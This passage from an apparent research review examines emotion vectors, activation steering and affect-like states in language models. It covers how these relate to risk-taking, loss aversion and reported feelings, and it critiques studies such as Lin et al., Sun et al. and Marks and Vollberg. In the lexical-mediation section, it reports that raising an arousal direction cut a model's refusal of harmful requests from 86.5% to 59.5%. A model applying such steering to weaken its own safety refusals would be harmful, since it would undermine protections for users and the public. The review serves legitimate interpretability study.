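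However, film clips may be a weak way to test the idea. Their average effect in the meta-analysis by Wake and colleagues was 0.08, compared with 0.32 for written scenarios, although each figure is based on six results. The experiment also never tested anger by itself. *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over* (Masters et al., 2025) did find that feelings carried over to unrelated decisions, especially when the odds were unknown, but only in men. Its results also cast doubt on some claimed links between particular emotions and risk-taking.

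Incidental fear probably makes people a little more cautious in some settings and has no noticeable effect in others. This evidence is too weak to justify assuming that fear will make an AI system cautious. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) applies fear steering to a model that inspects earthquake damage, and cites the null result as a reason to test the effect directly.

The effects of fear and anger also depend on the source of the risk. Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez (2012), in *Emotion, Decision, and Risk*, asked participants to write about something that made them afraid or angry, and then to make choices for substantial sums of money. Frightened participants were more risk-averse than angry ones in lotteries, but much less risk-averse in games where the uncertainty came from another person's behaviour. Wake and colleagues point out that the safe payoff in these games required participants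 to give up on cooperating, which carries its own social risk. An agent that negotiates with people or other agents faces uncertainty about others' behaviour more often than it faces lotteries.

Whether an emotion improves decisions depends on the payoffs, as in the coin experiment by Shiv and colleagues. The Harvard Kennedy School describes experiments in which angry men earned more than men in a neutral mood because every gamble rewarded risk-taking. The researchers left open whether angry men would avoid gambles that lose money on average.

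### Predictions for language models

A language model that relies on something like the affect heuristic should rate risky things as less beneficial and beneficial things as less risky. Finding this inverse relation by giving a model the Australian students' survey would not be enough to show that it relies on such a heuristic. Models learn from human writing, and people who praise a technology often play down its dangers, so a model could produce the same relation by repeating common opinion.

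A better test would use invented products whose risks and benefits the experimenter sets independently, so that the correct correlation between them is zero. The model would rate risk and benefit in separate conversations. The experimenter could add a paragraph about benefits alone and see whether the risk rating falls. To show that an affect-like state is responsible, the experimenter would also have to make the model's internal reaction to the product more favourable and check that its benefit rating rises while its risk rating falls.

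The closest equivalent of time pressure is to make the model answer without reasoning first. If models behave like the students, the inverse relation should be weaker when they reason first. But Tak and colleagues found that reasoning brought models closer to maximising expected value and also made them more sensitive to induced emotion, so it could either weaken or strengthen the relation.

Emotion from an unrelated source should also carry over to later decisions. For example, an agent might read a distressing message from a user, finish that task, and then decide whether to approve a risky payment. Its decision should be compared with the one it makes about the same payment after a neutral message of similar length. Telling the model to act frightened would be a worse test, because it might refuse the payment just to follow the instruction. If the distressing message had no effect, that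 would not show that the model differs from people, since the film clips had no effect on people either.

Fear should reduce risk-taking and anger should increase it, most clearly in lotteries with stated odds. This prediction can rule out simpler explanations. For example, if steering only made the model gloomier about everything, fear and anger should have similar effects. The human evidence gives less reason to expect a difference in estimates of bad events, since Lu and colleagues found that anger and fear both went with pessimism.

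The appraisal account can also be tested directly. Fear should lower a model's ratings of how predictable and controllable a situation is, and anger should raise them. If the prompt states clearly how much control the agent has, the effects of fear and anger should differ less, as they did when people judged unambiguous events.

Models' training data probably also includes Lerner and Keltner's findings, so a prompt that names an emotion could produce the expected result by imitation. Steering an internal pattern without mentioning any emotion only reduces this problem, because the model may have learned that pattern from stories in which frightened characters avoid risks and angry ones take them.

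## How emotion-like states are found and changed inside a model

To steer a model towards fear without mentioning fear, researchers have to find the internal pattern that corresponds to it. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, or stage of processing, it represents every token as a list of numbers, usually thousands, called an activation. An emotion vector is a direction in the space of these activations that corresponds to one emotion.

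Such directions probably exist because tracking a character's emotions helps a model predict text. A desperate character in a novel, for example, makes different choices from a calm one. Developers later train the model to play an assistant. Anthropic compares the result to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

### Making an emotion vector

For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, with a character experiencing the emotion in each story. They recorded the model's activations as it processed the stories, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions.

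Suppose an activation had only two numbers. If activations average (3, 1) over the fear stories and (1, 2) over the stories for all emotions, the fear vector is (3 − 1, 1 − 2) = (2, −1). The subtraction removes whatever all the stories share, such as being short pieces of fiction, but not things that tend to accompany fear, such as darkness or hospitals. To reduce such problems, Sofroniew and colleagues also removed the directions along which activations vary most across unemotional text, though they expect some confounds to remain.

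Some researchers instead subtract the average for neutral texts. Their vectors for joy and sadness then both include whatever distinguishes emotional writing from neutral writing, so the two vectors may have some of the same effects.

Researchers can also use a vector to measure how strongly a new text evokes the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain, varying only the dose. The readings shifted as the dose became dangerous, so the vectors respond to the meaning of a number, not just to emotional words. In this test, the danger was to the user rather than to the model.

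### The same patterns in other models

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the procedure on Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, two small models that anyone can download and inspect. They used nine stories for each of the 171 emotions. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors differs most. If this first component separates pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, each emotion's position along it should correlate with human ratings of its pleasantness, or valence. At the best layer, the correlation was 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, compared with 0.81 in Claude.

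These peaks are somewhat inflated because each is the highest value from 30 or more layers. In Apertus, the correlation was close to zero for the first half of the network and then rose above 0.60 by layer 21 of 32. In Gemma, it peaked at layer 16 of 42 and then fell sharply. The overall arrangement of Gemma's emotion vectors barely changed as the correlation fell, so information about pleasantness probably remained but no longer lay along the main direction. A vector that works at one layer may therefore fail at another.

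The second component should match arousal, which is how activated or calm an emotion is. How well it did depended on which model wrote the stories. The correlation reached 0.45 with Gemma's stories but no more than 0.21 with Apertus's, compared with 0.66 in Claude. Van der Ben and colleagues did not steer either model, so they showed that the models represent pleasantness, but not that they use it when they choose.

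Even accurate measures of valence and arousal would not be enough to study risk, because fear and anger score almost the same on both. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B rate emotion words on scales from −1 to 1. The model rated fear −0.70 for valence and 0.80 for arousal, and anger −0.67 and 0.87. Neither scale measures certainty or control, the appraisals that separate the two emotions in Lerner and Keltner's account.

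Models seem to represent such appraisals. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) changed models' internal representations of appraisals and found that the output changed as appraisal theory predicts. But the models in that study were inferring people's emotions, not making decisions.

### Steering and priming

Activation steering adds an emotion vector to the model's activations while it runs:

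h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the emotion vector and α is the strength. In the two-number example, an activation of (4, 4) steered towards fear with α = 0.5 becomes (4, 4) + 0.5 × (2, −1) = (5, 3.5). The later layers then use the altered numbers. A negative α pushes the model away from fear. Steering leaves the prompt and the model's weights unchanged.

Researchers choose which layers and tokens to steer, and the steering strength, α. Values of α from different experiments are not directly comparable, because their effect depends on the size of the vector and the activations. Sun and colleagues needed an α about seven times larger in Qwen3 models than in Llama. If α is too large, the model stops producing normal text, so careful researchers also check that the steered model can still do unrelated tasks. At low strengths, Sun and colleagues' steering changed Llama's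 accuracy on maths problems by no more than one percentage point.

Emotion priming adds emotional text to the prompt, whereas steering changes the model's activations directly. Sun and colleagues placed 15 upsetting sentences, such as "Your career is completely ruined", before 750 requests. All 15 moved the model's activations towards unpleasantness and low arousal and raised its refusal rate from 34% by up to 30 percentage points. This suggests that priming and steering work partly through the same internal directions.

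But priming also adds information. An agent that reads that its user has just lost his savings has a good reason to decline a gamble, whether or not an affect-like state is involved. Steering avoids this problem because it adds no text, but it can push activations into combinations that no ordinary text would produce, so the results may reveal little about how the model behaves in normal use.

### Small models in strategic games

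Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of how steering affects strategic choices, reported in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*. They used 23 small models, with 270 million to about 4 billion parameters, from families such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Phi. They made vectors for anger, happiness, fear, disgust, sadness and surprise from 241 descriptions of emotional events written by members of the public. They added these vectors to the middle third of each model's layers, then had the models play seven games.

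| Game | What the player decides |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Whether to cooperate or gain at the other player's expense |
| Stag hunt | Whether to join a project that pays well only if others join too, or take a smaller, safer reward |
| Escalation game | Whether to keep bidding for a prize when losing bidders must pay too |
| Trust game | How much to entrust to another player, or how much to give back |
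| Ultimatum game | How to divide a sum, or whether to reject the division and leave both players with nothing |
| Sealed-bid auction | How much to bid without seeing other bids, when losers get no refund |
| Beauty contest | What number to guess, when the right answer depends on everyone else's guesses |

Models' training data probably includes textbook descriptions of these games, so Lin and colleagues disguised the games as about 17,000 scenarios from the board game Diplomacy, the video game StarCraft II and invented workplaces.

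Their first measure, normalised drift magnitude, is how far steering moves a choice as a share of the possible range:

drift = average of |steered choice − neutral choice| ÷ range

The second, normalised aligned drift, counts movement as positive if it goes the way human studies predict and negative if it goes the other way:

aligned drift = average of d × (steered choice − neutral choice) ÷ range

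Here d is +1 if the emotion should increase the behaviour, −1 if it should decrease it, and 0 if the human evidence predicts no clear effect. Suppose a model can entrust up to $10 to another player, and it entrusts $6 normally and $4 when steered towards fear. The drift is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. Fear should reduce trust, so the aligned drift is also 0.2. If the steered model had entrusted $8, the drift would still be 0.2 but the aligned drift would be −0.2.

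The models moved a lot, but mostly not in the human direction. Across all 23 models, the average drift was 0.26 when they reasoned step by step before answering and 0.22 when they didn't, while the average aligned drift was 0.03 in both cases. Part of the gap between drift and aligned drift comes from the measure itself, because d is 0 for 19 of the 42 combinations of game and emotion, and movement there counts as drift but never as aligned drift. This can't account for a gap this large, though. The three Gemma models had drifts of 0.22 to 0.28 and aligned drifts of almost exactly zero.

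About half of the aligned drift came from a single decision, whether to reject an offer in the ultimatum game. In the human studies, anger and sadness both make rejection more likely. A vector that only made a model more negative would therefore score well in this game without capturing the differences between emotions.

The escalation game is the closest to chasing losses. People tend to persist when angry and quit sooner when afraid. Lin and colleagues report that several models reversed this pattern, including Qwen2.5-0.5B, with an aligned drift of −0.014, and InternVL3-1B, with −0.015. "Reversal" seems too strong, because these drifts are only about 1.5% of the range, while the two models' choices moved by 42% and 37% of it. The steered choices were nearly unrelated to the human pattern.

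Drift was larger with step-by-step reasoning in 18 of the 23 models. Lin and colleagues suggest that a small bias early in the reasoning gets reinforced as the text grows. In the Qwen3 models, longer reasoning went with larger shifts and more emotional words, although longer texts contain more words of every kind. Flagging suspicious reasoning and asking the model to reconsider reduced drift only slightly, by 0.009 to 0.019 in the five models tested.

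### The random-direction control

A steered model might change its choice because the vector represents an emotion, or because any disturbance of that size would have changed it. The random-direction control helps distinguish these explanations by steering with a vector of the same size in a random direction. Lin and colleagues included random vectors in their main results, and the comparison weakens the claim that emotion changed the choices. The figures below are for step-by-step reasoning, and the last row averages all 23 models.

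| Model | Drift, emotion vectors | Drift, random vectors | Aligned drift, emotion vectors | Aligned drift, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.393 | 0.401 | 0.063 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.376 | 0.384 | 0.061 | 0.008 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.246 | 0.252 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| InternVL3-1B | 0.322 | 0.328 | 0.071 | 0.004 |
| Average | 0.256 | 0.263 | 0.030 | 0.003 |

Random vectors moved choices slightly further than emotion vectors in all 23 models with step-by-step reasoning, and in 20 without it. The size of the shifts therefore shows that small models change their answers easily when something disturbs their activations, and is not evidence of an emotional effect. With reasoning, the gap between the two kinds of vector was 0.005 to 0.008 in every model. Results from such different models would normally vary more, so the random-vector figures should be checked against the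 raw data.

The finding about reasoning has the same problem, because random vectors also produced larger shifts with step-by-step reasoning in 19 of the 23 models. A likely explanation is that a long chain of reasoning gives any disturbance more chances to change the text that follows.

Statistical significance doesn't establish the claim either. When Lin and colleagues let three Qwen2.5 models answer with some randomness, 256 of 378 steered conditions differed significantly from the neutral one. This shows that steering changed the choices, but random steering might have changed them too.

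The remaining aligned drift averaged 0.030 for emotion vectors and 0.003 for random ones. The emotion vectors seem to push choices in the human direction, but the effect is small and depends heavily on the ultimatum game.

The vectors themselves may be part of the problem. Lin and colleagues tested them by steering one layer at a time and asking the model to name its emotion. At a strength of 1, which is within the range used in the games, the fear vector made "fear" the most likely answer at none of the 88 layers in the Qwen2.5 models, while the anger vector made "anger" the most likely answer at 20. Even at a strength of 40, the fear vector worked at only seven layers. Steering many layers at once, as they did in the games, should have a stronger effect, but the fear vector still looks weak.

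Their method may explain why. They took the first principal component of mean-centred vectors for each emotion instead of using the difference between averages directly. Centring removes what the texts have in common, so this component may capture differences among the fear texts, such as topic, more than fear itself. A better vector might have produced a clearer result.

Other experiments show that a targeted vector can have a much larger effect than a random one. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) describes steering the model OLMo towards or away from a story feature labelled "social". At the two highest strengths, a random vector reduced the feature by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. Compared with that random vector, steering towards the feature raised it by 24 and 34 points, and steering away lowered it by 18 and 25. A single random vector is still a limited control, since another might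 have had a different effect. A good experiment would use many.

Emotion vectors also have selective effects when a model is asked to name an emotion. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), vectors made from images made a model more likely to name the matching emotion and, on average, less likely to name the other five. The games give much weaker evidence that vectors have such emotion-specific effects on choices.

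### Lexical mediation

Even if an emotion vector clearly changes an agent's decisions more than random vectors do, it might work by making certain answer words more likely. Suppose an agent must reply "accept" or "reject" to a trade, and researchers steer it with a sadness vector. If the vector makes negative words more likely in general, the agent may write "reject" without having become more pessimistic about the trade. Sun and colleagues call this kind of effect lexical mediation.

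Researchers studying why emotion affects whether models refuse harmful requests combined the emotion vectors for Llama-3.1-8B into one direction for valence and one for arousal. The model normally refused 86.5% of requests in a standard set. Raising arousal reduced this to 59.5%, and lowering it by the same amount increased it to 93.5%. Random directions changed refusal rates by no more than two or three percentage points, so this effect, unlike the drift in the games, was specific to the arousal direction.

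The model's refusals tend to use particular words, such as "I can't", which appeared in 77% of them and in none of its helpful answers. Refusal words lie on the unpleasant side of the valence direction, and words that begin helpful answers lie on the pleasant side. When Sun and colleagues raised arousal, the probability that the model would start with a refusal word fell from 89.6% to 65.4%, roughly in step with the refusal rate.

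To test whether these words caused the change, Sun and colleagues steered the model towards lower arousal while freezing the scores of 21 refusal and compliance tokens at their unsteered values. Freezing these tokens cut refusals from 90.0% to 44.0%, while freezing 21 random tokens had no effect. They take this as confirmation that the word probabilities are part of refusal itself. The result is weaker evidence that steering works through these words, because the freeze also cut refusals from 86.5% to 26.0% without steering, which shows that the freeze itself disrupts refusal.

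A fairer comparison is between the two frozen conditions, where the model refused 26.0% of requests without steering and 44.0% with it. If steering worked only through the 21 tokens, the two rates should have been equal. It must also have acted in some other way, perhaps through words that were not on the list. Sun and colleagues accept that lexical mediation may be only one of several mechanisms.

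The results for individual emotions fit the explanation poorly. Joy is on the pleasant side, with the words that begin helpful answers, but at the same strength the joy vector raised refusals to 95.5% and the sadness vector to 98.5%. This may be because Sun and colleagues subtracted neutral texts when they made the vectors, which leaves joy and sadness with a shared component. They also tested sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), but not risky choices.

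For gambles, it is still a serious possibility that an emotion-like state only changes which words the model favors, because answers such as "safe" and "risky" have emotional associations. Lin and colleagues replaced emotional wording in their answer options for this reason. An experimenter can also label the options A and B, swap the labels between trials, or ask the model to name a price for the gamble. If fear only makes the word "decline" more likely, a developer could remove the effect by renaming a button, but that wouldn't help if fear changes how the model values the trade.

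A stronger test is to steer the model while it reads an option and stop before it answers. Sofroniew and colleagues did something similar when they had a model choose between two activities labelled A and B, and steered only the tokens that described one of them. A "blissful" vector raised that activity's preference score by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players. With an increase that large, an activity that had been chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time. A general preference for certain answer words can't easily explain this, because the letters have no emotional meaning and the vector was added to only one option. The vector might still have changed how the model understood the description, so a test on gambles should also ask the steered model to repeat the odds and payoffs.

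### Whether these states deserve to be called emotions

Goldenberg and Gross argue that such experiments have found knowledge about emotions, not functional emotions. Their first argument is that the vectors are more consistent than human emotions. The same event can frighten one person and excite another, and brain imaging has not found a region that responds consistently and specifically to each emotion. A consistent fear vector therefore looks to them like a record of what the word "fear" means. They also published an article in *Nature Human Behaviour* with a more definite title, *Large language models do not have emotions*.

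This argument seems weak, because the consistency comes largely from the method. A vector is an average over many stories, so it leaves out how they differ. The model's response to each frightening text could vary a great deal around that average. Pleasantness also appeared at very different depths in Apertus and Gemma, so models do not all represent emotions in the same way.

Their objection about reorganisation is harder to answer. To count these states as emotions, they would want evidence of lasting changes in attention, processing speed, and the type and likelihood of responses. They don't require a body or conscious feeling. They accept that a crowd can have a collective emotion if a threat narrows its attention and speeds up its decisions, and they would apply the same standard to a language model.

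The best reply is still that reorganisation could happen over a whole task. Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotional state that persists by itself in the model's activity, but the model can refer back to the emotion it represented at earlier tokens. A threat at the start of a task could therefore affect a much later decision without the emotion staying active in between. An agent can also decide faster by writing less before it commits, as it would if fear led it to place an order after 50 tokens of reasoning instead of 500.

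*Functional Emotion Without Character* takes the middle position that current models have a "limited but genuine" form of emotional organisation. This seems fair, because there is good evidence that emotion representations affect behaviour, but not yet that they produce combined changes in attention, memory and readiness to act.

*Do bots feel bad?* adds that a state might track good and bad events without working like pleasure or displeasure. It could be a judgment that something is bad, or a belief about how a character feels. One difference is that displeasure motivates people to change the feeling itself as well as its cause. Someone with a headache may take a painkiller even if it doesn't treat the cause. A comparable test would give an agent a free action that reduced its fear-like state but left the risky trade unchanged, and check whether the agent used it more often when the state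 was stronger.

An experiment could test for reorganisation directly. An agent might read a short opening message and then 20 facts about a proposed trade, three of them warnings. Researchers would steer it towards fear during the opening message only, then measure how much attention it gave to the warnings, how much it wrote before deciding, and how many later decisions the steering affected. They would repeat the test with many random vectors of the same size. If steering towards fear drew attention to the warnings, shortened the reasoning and affected several later decisions, and the random vectors did not, the agent would show much of what Goldenberg and Gross require.

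## What models say outcomes would feel like, and what they choose

Researchers can tell whether an emotion has changed an agent's risk decisions only if they know how the agent decides without it. They can also ask a model how an outcome would feel and check whether the answer predicts its choice, which is simpler than steering.

### Risk attitude without an induced emotion

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, separated risk attitude from perceived danger in six models and 100 people. The models and people flew a drone across a grid with walls and hidden wind, assigned an urgency level to a simulated patient with changing vital signs, and divided money among assets of low, medium and high volatility. In every trial they also rated the danger from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the decisions into five categories, from most cautious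 (1) to most aggressive (5). For each model and task, they then fitted a curve of the expected decision at each level of perceived danger.

Each curve yielded two measures. Risk sensitivity is the slope, which shows how sharply decisions become more cautious as perceived danger rises. Risk attitude bias is the area under the curve, which averages the decision over all levels of danger. An agent whose decisions fell in a straight line from 5 at no danger to 1 at maximum danger would have a bias score of 3. An agent that chose category 3 at every level of perceived danger would have the same bias score but a sensitivity of zero.

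Five of the six models kept the same order of risk attitude bias in all three tasks. From most to least cautious, they were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 Max and GPT-5.2. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive model in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Random orderings would agree this well less than once in 2,000 attempts, even if any one model could be left out. The order for risk sensitivity changed from task to task. The differences between models seem modest, since all six fell within a narrow part of the human range, though any six participants would probably span less of that range than 100 do.

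This order may not reflect risk attitude alone. Suppose two models treat a patient as equally urgent, but one rates the danger at 60 and the other at 40. The first will look more aggressive because it took the same action at a higher rating. A model that habitually gives high ratings could rank as aggressive in every task. The drone measure also counts moves up or down as cautious corrections, even though the wind pushed the drone left or right and those moves could not undo the push.

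Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, avoided danger ratings by stating the risk in the prompt. Twelve models chose between portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation (how widely the returns vary), and had to answer immediately with a letter. Buchanan and Foster modelled the value of a portfolio as

value = return − a × (standard deviation² + return²)

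where a higher a means more risk aversion. Every model was risk averse, with a ranging from 0.0031 in Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 in Ministral-3-8B. Suppose one portfolio returns 8% with a standard deviation of 15%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. By this formula, Qwen3-8B should pick the riskier one and Ministral-3-8B the safer one.

The models ranked portfolios consistently, but the strength of their preferences shifted when the options swapped places or when a clearly worse third option was added. In a steering experiment, such a shift could flip a close choice and be mistaken for an effect of emotion. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched those levels, so developers can set risk aversion directly.

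A model's lottery choices may be a poor guide to how it handles risk elsewhere. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave 54 models risk surveys, lotteries and dilemmas written by real people, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. They kept the 29 models that answered competently and consistently. Models with higher survey scores gave riskier advice, but lottery choices did not predict the advice. Five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, roughly fitted the same trend. The advice did not detectably vary with the asker's own risk attitude, which would be a drawback in an agent meant to act on its user's behalf.

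Fish and colleagues also found that most Claude models were relatively tolerant of risk in the survey but relatively averse to it in lotteries with large prizes. A model's risk attitude therefore seems to depend partly on the kind of question. When the prize was only $10, models often treated the lottery as a maths problem and picked the option with the higher expected value. The differences between models became clear only when prizes reached about $1,000.

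### How winning and losing would feel

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, used small stakes of this kind to compare reported feelings with choices. They tested nine assistants, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.3. They also used older data from Llama-3.1-405B, a base model trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant.

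The rating task described picking one of two shapes at random. The correct shape would win a stated amount, or lose it in other trials, and the wrong shape would do nothing. The model rated how it would feel about the win or loss, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). There were 20 amounts, from £0.20 to £12. Marks and Vollberg asked for the ratings in three ways:

- singly, with each outcome in a separate prompt
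- in sequence, with the model's earlier answers in view
- all together, as one numbered list.

All nine assistants rated outcomes singly, in 30 separate runs each. Only Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano did all three versions.

Marks and Vollberg then fitted curves of this form, separately for gains and losses:

rating = scale × amount^ρ

The scale is the rating for £1, and a lower ρ means the curve flattens more. Ten times as much money gets ten times the rating if ρ is 1, but only about 1.6 times the rating if ρ is 0.2. The table shows the ratings the fitted curves give for £1 and £10.

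| Model | How it rated outcomes | Win £1 | Win £10 | Lose £1 | Lose £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Singly | +18 | +29 | −15 | −23 |
| Kimi K2.5 | With earlier answers in view | +11 | +40 | −13 | −42 |
| Kimi K2.5 | All together | +5 | +42 | −6 | −44 |
| GPT-5 nano | Singly | +27 | +39 | −23 | −34 |
| GPT-5 nano | With earlier answers in view | +21 | +46 | −16 | −46 |
| GPT-5 nano | All together | +2 | +15 | −2 | −15 |

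When the nine assistants rated outcomes one at a time, ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37, so the curves were very flat. GPT-4o mini was the extreme case, rating almost every win near +50 and almost every loss near −30. When Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano rated all the outcomes together, ρ rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, making the curves nearly straight. With earlier answers in view, ρ was between 0.34 and 0.56, though individual runs varied widely.

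A model's ratings can rise in a straight line with the amount of money even if the model hasn't weighed up the outcomes. In 25 of its 30 runs with the full list, GPT-5 nano rated each feeling as the amount of money, rounded to a whole number, so winning £12 was +12 and losing £12 was −12. Marks and Vollberg count these as legitimate ratings, but the numbers look more like copied amounts than judgments about how the money would feel.

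Models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses, which Marks and Vollberg call "silicon gain amplification". Eight of the nine assistants did this when they rated outcomes one at a time. Gemini 3 Flash put wins of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale, but losses of the same size only about halfway down. The exception, Llama-3.1-70B, rated losses more strongly below about £2 and gains more strongly above it. Two models did all three versions. When they could compare outcomes, the difference mostly shrank or disappeared, and for Kimi K2.5 it reversed slightly in the full-list version.

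Both models repeated the tasks with percentage changes in a stock's price, and the results were similar. Ratings were again closer to linear the more the task involved comparing outcomes, and gains were rated more strongly than losses only when the models rated each outcome on its own.

Training assistants to sound positive is probably not the only cause of the stronger ratings for gains, because the base model had the same bias, with an average scale of 36.9 for gains and 28.3 for losses. This evidence is preliminary because the base model's data came from an earlier version of the prompt. Marks and Vollberg suggest that models may learn the bias from human writing, where positive words are more common than negative ones. The limits of the rating scale might explain some of the flattening, but not why gains and losses differ.

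### What the models chose

In the choice task, models chose between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Some gambles could end in a win or a loss, and the sure amount was £0. Others could end in a win or nothing, with a smaller win as the sure amount, or in a loss or nothing, with a smaller loss as the sure amount.

Most models largely followed expected value. Five of the nine took the gamble in at least 94% of the trials where it was better on average, and in no more than 10% of those where it was worse. When the two options were equal on average, most models usually took the sure option. GPT-4o mini was much less accurate, taking 54% of the gambles that were worse on average, and Llama 4 Maverick rarely gambled.

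The estimates of lambda ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 in people. The highest was Llama 4 Maverick's, but none of the money-based formulas fitted that model's choices well. The other eight models had estimates between 0.88 and 1.19. If we ignore the curvature of the value function, a model with a lambda of 1.05 would accept a coin flip that could lose it £10 if it could win more than £10.50, while a typical person would want a possible win of about £20.

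Gemini 3 Flash would have done badly if it had chosen by its single ratings. A coin flip that wins £5 or loses £10 loses £2.50 on average. The model's fitted ratings are about +48 for the win and −30 for the loss, so if it chose by them, it would accept the flip. It actually took only 6% of gambles that were worse than the sure option.

Marks and Vollberg tested this link formally. They replaced the amounts of money in each choice with values from the same run's rating curve, and checked whether these values predicted the choice better than formulas based on money, such as expected value and prospect theory. The money-based formulas predicted GPT-5 nano's choices much better, even in the most informative version of the test, where the model could see its earlier ratings as it chose.

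The result for Kimi K2.5 was less clear. Its ratings predicted 86% of its choices in the gambling task, compared with 76% for the best money-based formula. But that formula used the same settings for all 30 runs, while the rating curves differed between runs. When Marks and Vollberg fitted prospect theory to each run separately, the money-based formula again scored better than the ratings. In the stock task, the ratings had a smaller advantage that could have been due to chance, and it also disappeared when the formula was fitted to each run separately.

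Kimi K2.5's choices also got worse, by expected value, when it could see its earlier ratings. In the stock task, where the history contained only ratings, it bought 92% of the stocks with a positive expected return, down from almost 100%, and 4% of those with a negative expected return, up from none. The ratings may have interfered with its choices, or the longer prompt alone may have caused mistakes. GPT-5 nano's stock choices barely changed.

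### When people's feelings predict their choices

Reported feelings did help predict choices in the human experiment behind this design. In *Models of Affective Decision Making* (Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues, 2016), 56 people rated how they expected to feel, or did feel, about winning and losing £0.20 to £12. They also made about 300 choices between gambles and sure amounts, and two randomly chosen trials counted for real money.

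People's ratings also flattened as amounts grew, with a ρ of 0.51 for expected feelings and 0.43 for experienced ones. At 0.51, people expect winning £10 to feel about 1.4 times as good as winning £5. The models' single ratings were much flatter, but people rated outcomes one after another and could remember the earlier ones. Models that could see their earlier answers are a closer comparison, and their ρ was similar to the human values.

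People rated gains and losses about equally strongly, yet were still loss averse when they chose. Charpentier and colleagues explained this with a formula that gives feelings different weights:

score = w_gain × 0.5 × F(gain) − w_loss × 0.5 × F(loss) − w_sure × F(sure gain)

F is the strength of the feeling about each amount, and a higher score makes gambling more likely. If the choice is between a sure £0 and a coin flip that wins £10 or loses £6, the last term is zero. With a ρ of 0.51, the win feels about 1.3 times as strong as the loss. Someone who gives both feelings equal weight will lean towards accepting the gamble, but will lean towards refusing if they give the loss more than about 1.3 times the weight of the win.

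On average, people gave more weight to their feelings about losses than to their feelings about wins, but only when a gamble could lead to either a win or a loss. People who weighted losses more heavily in this way were more loss averse and gambled less. Charpentier and colleagues compared formulas on 100 random splits of the choices, and in 99 of them feelings predicted choices better than all five money-based formulas. Some of the money-based formulas included each person's own loss aversion and risk aversion, so people's ratings passed a test similar to the one Kimi K2.5's ratings failed. However, Charpentier and colleagues fitted the weights on feelings to each person, whereas Marks and Vollberg used one set of weights for all 30 runs. This put the model's ratings at a disadvantage against prospect theory, which was fitted separately to each run.

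Even in people, the link between feelings and choices depends on which feeling researchers ask about. *Expected Valence Predicts Choice in a Recurrent Decision Task* reports that the pleasantness people expected from an outcome predicted their choices, while their current feelings did not. In *Time matters*, both current and expected feelings could predict choices, depending on the situation and the person. *The continuous and changing impact of affect on risky decision-making* reports that people were more averse to losses and risk when they felt more aroused before choosing, while how pleasant they felt had no reliable effect. Marks and Vollberg asked models only how happy or unhappy an outcome would make them, so they could have missed a link between arousal and the models' choices.

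### Reported feelings and internal states

The feeling a model reports may not be the state that drives its choice. A model rating a £10 loss on its own can draw on how people write about losing money, but when it chooses between that loss and a possible win, it can calculate which option pays more. An agent that consulted its reported feelings before trading would be biased towards gains, and its decisions could change with how many outcomes it rated at once.

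However, the results do not show that feelings and choices rest on separate values. Marks and Vollberg point out that a choice always involves a comparison, unlike a single rating. When models could compare outcomes, the difference between gains and losses mostly disappeared from their ratings too. Feelings can also explain little about choices between small gambles, because a model that calculates expected value correctly will choose the same option whatever feeling it reports.

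Self-reports can still be informative when a decision involves nothing to calculate. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, models' survey answers about their willingness to take risks predicted their advice on personal dilemmas. A better test of reported feelings might use the same dilemmas. For example, a model could rate how it would feel to retrain for a new career and fail, and researchers could check whether models that give more negative ratings advise against retraining more often.

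Internal states could still influence a model's choices even if the feelings it reports aren't linked to those choices. According to Damasio, a somatic marker can influence a person's choice without the person noticing it. Charpentier and colleagues likewise suggest that people may react more strongly to losses than their ratings show. A fear-like pattern in a model could make it give losses more weight without changing the feelings it reports.

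Researchers could look for such a pattern by measuring the fear vector's activation while the model reads "lose £10", once when it has to rate the loss and once when it has to choose. They could then compare how well the activation and the rating predict the model's refusals. To test whether the internal state causes the refusals, they could steer the model towards fear and see whether lambda rises above its usual level near 1.

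## Steered emotions in choices between gambles

Steering a model towards fear can push its loss-aversion parameter, lambda, above 1. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak and colleagues found this in Qwen3-4B, a small model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. They also measured how fear and anger changed its choices between lotteries and sure amounts, and repeated the tests on several other models.

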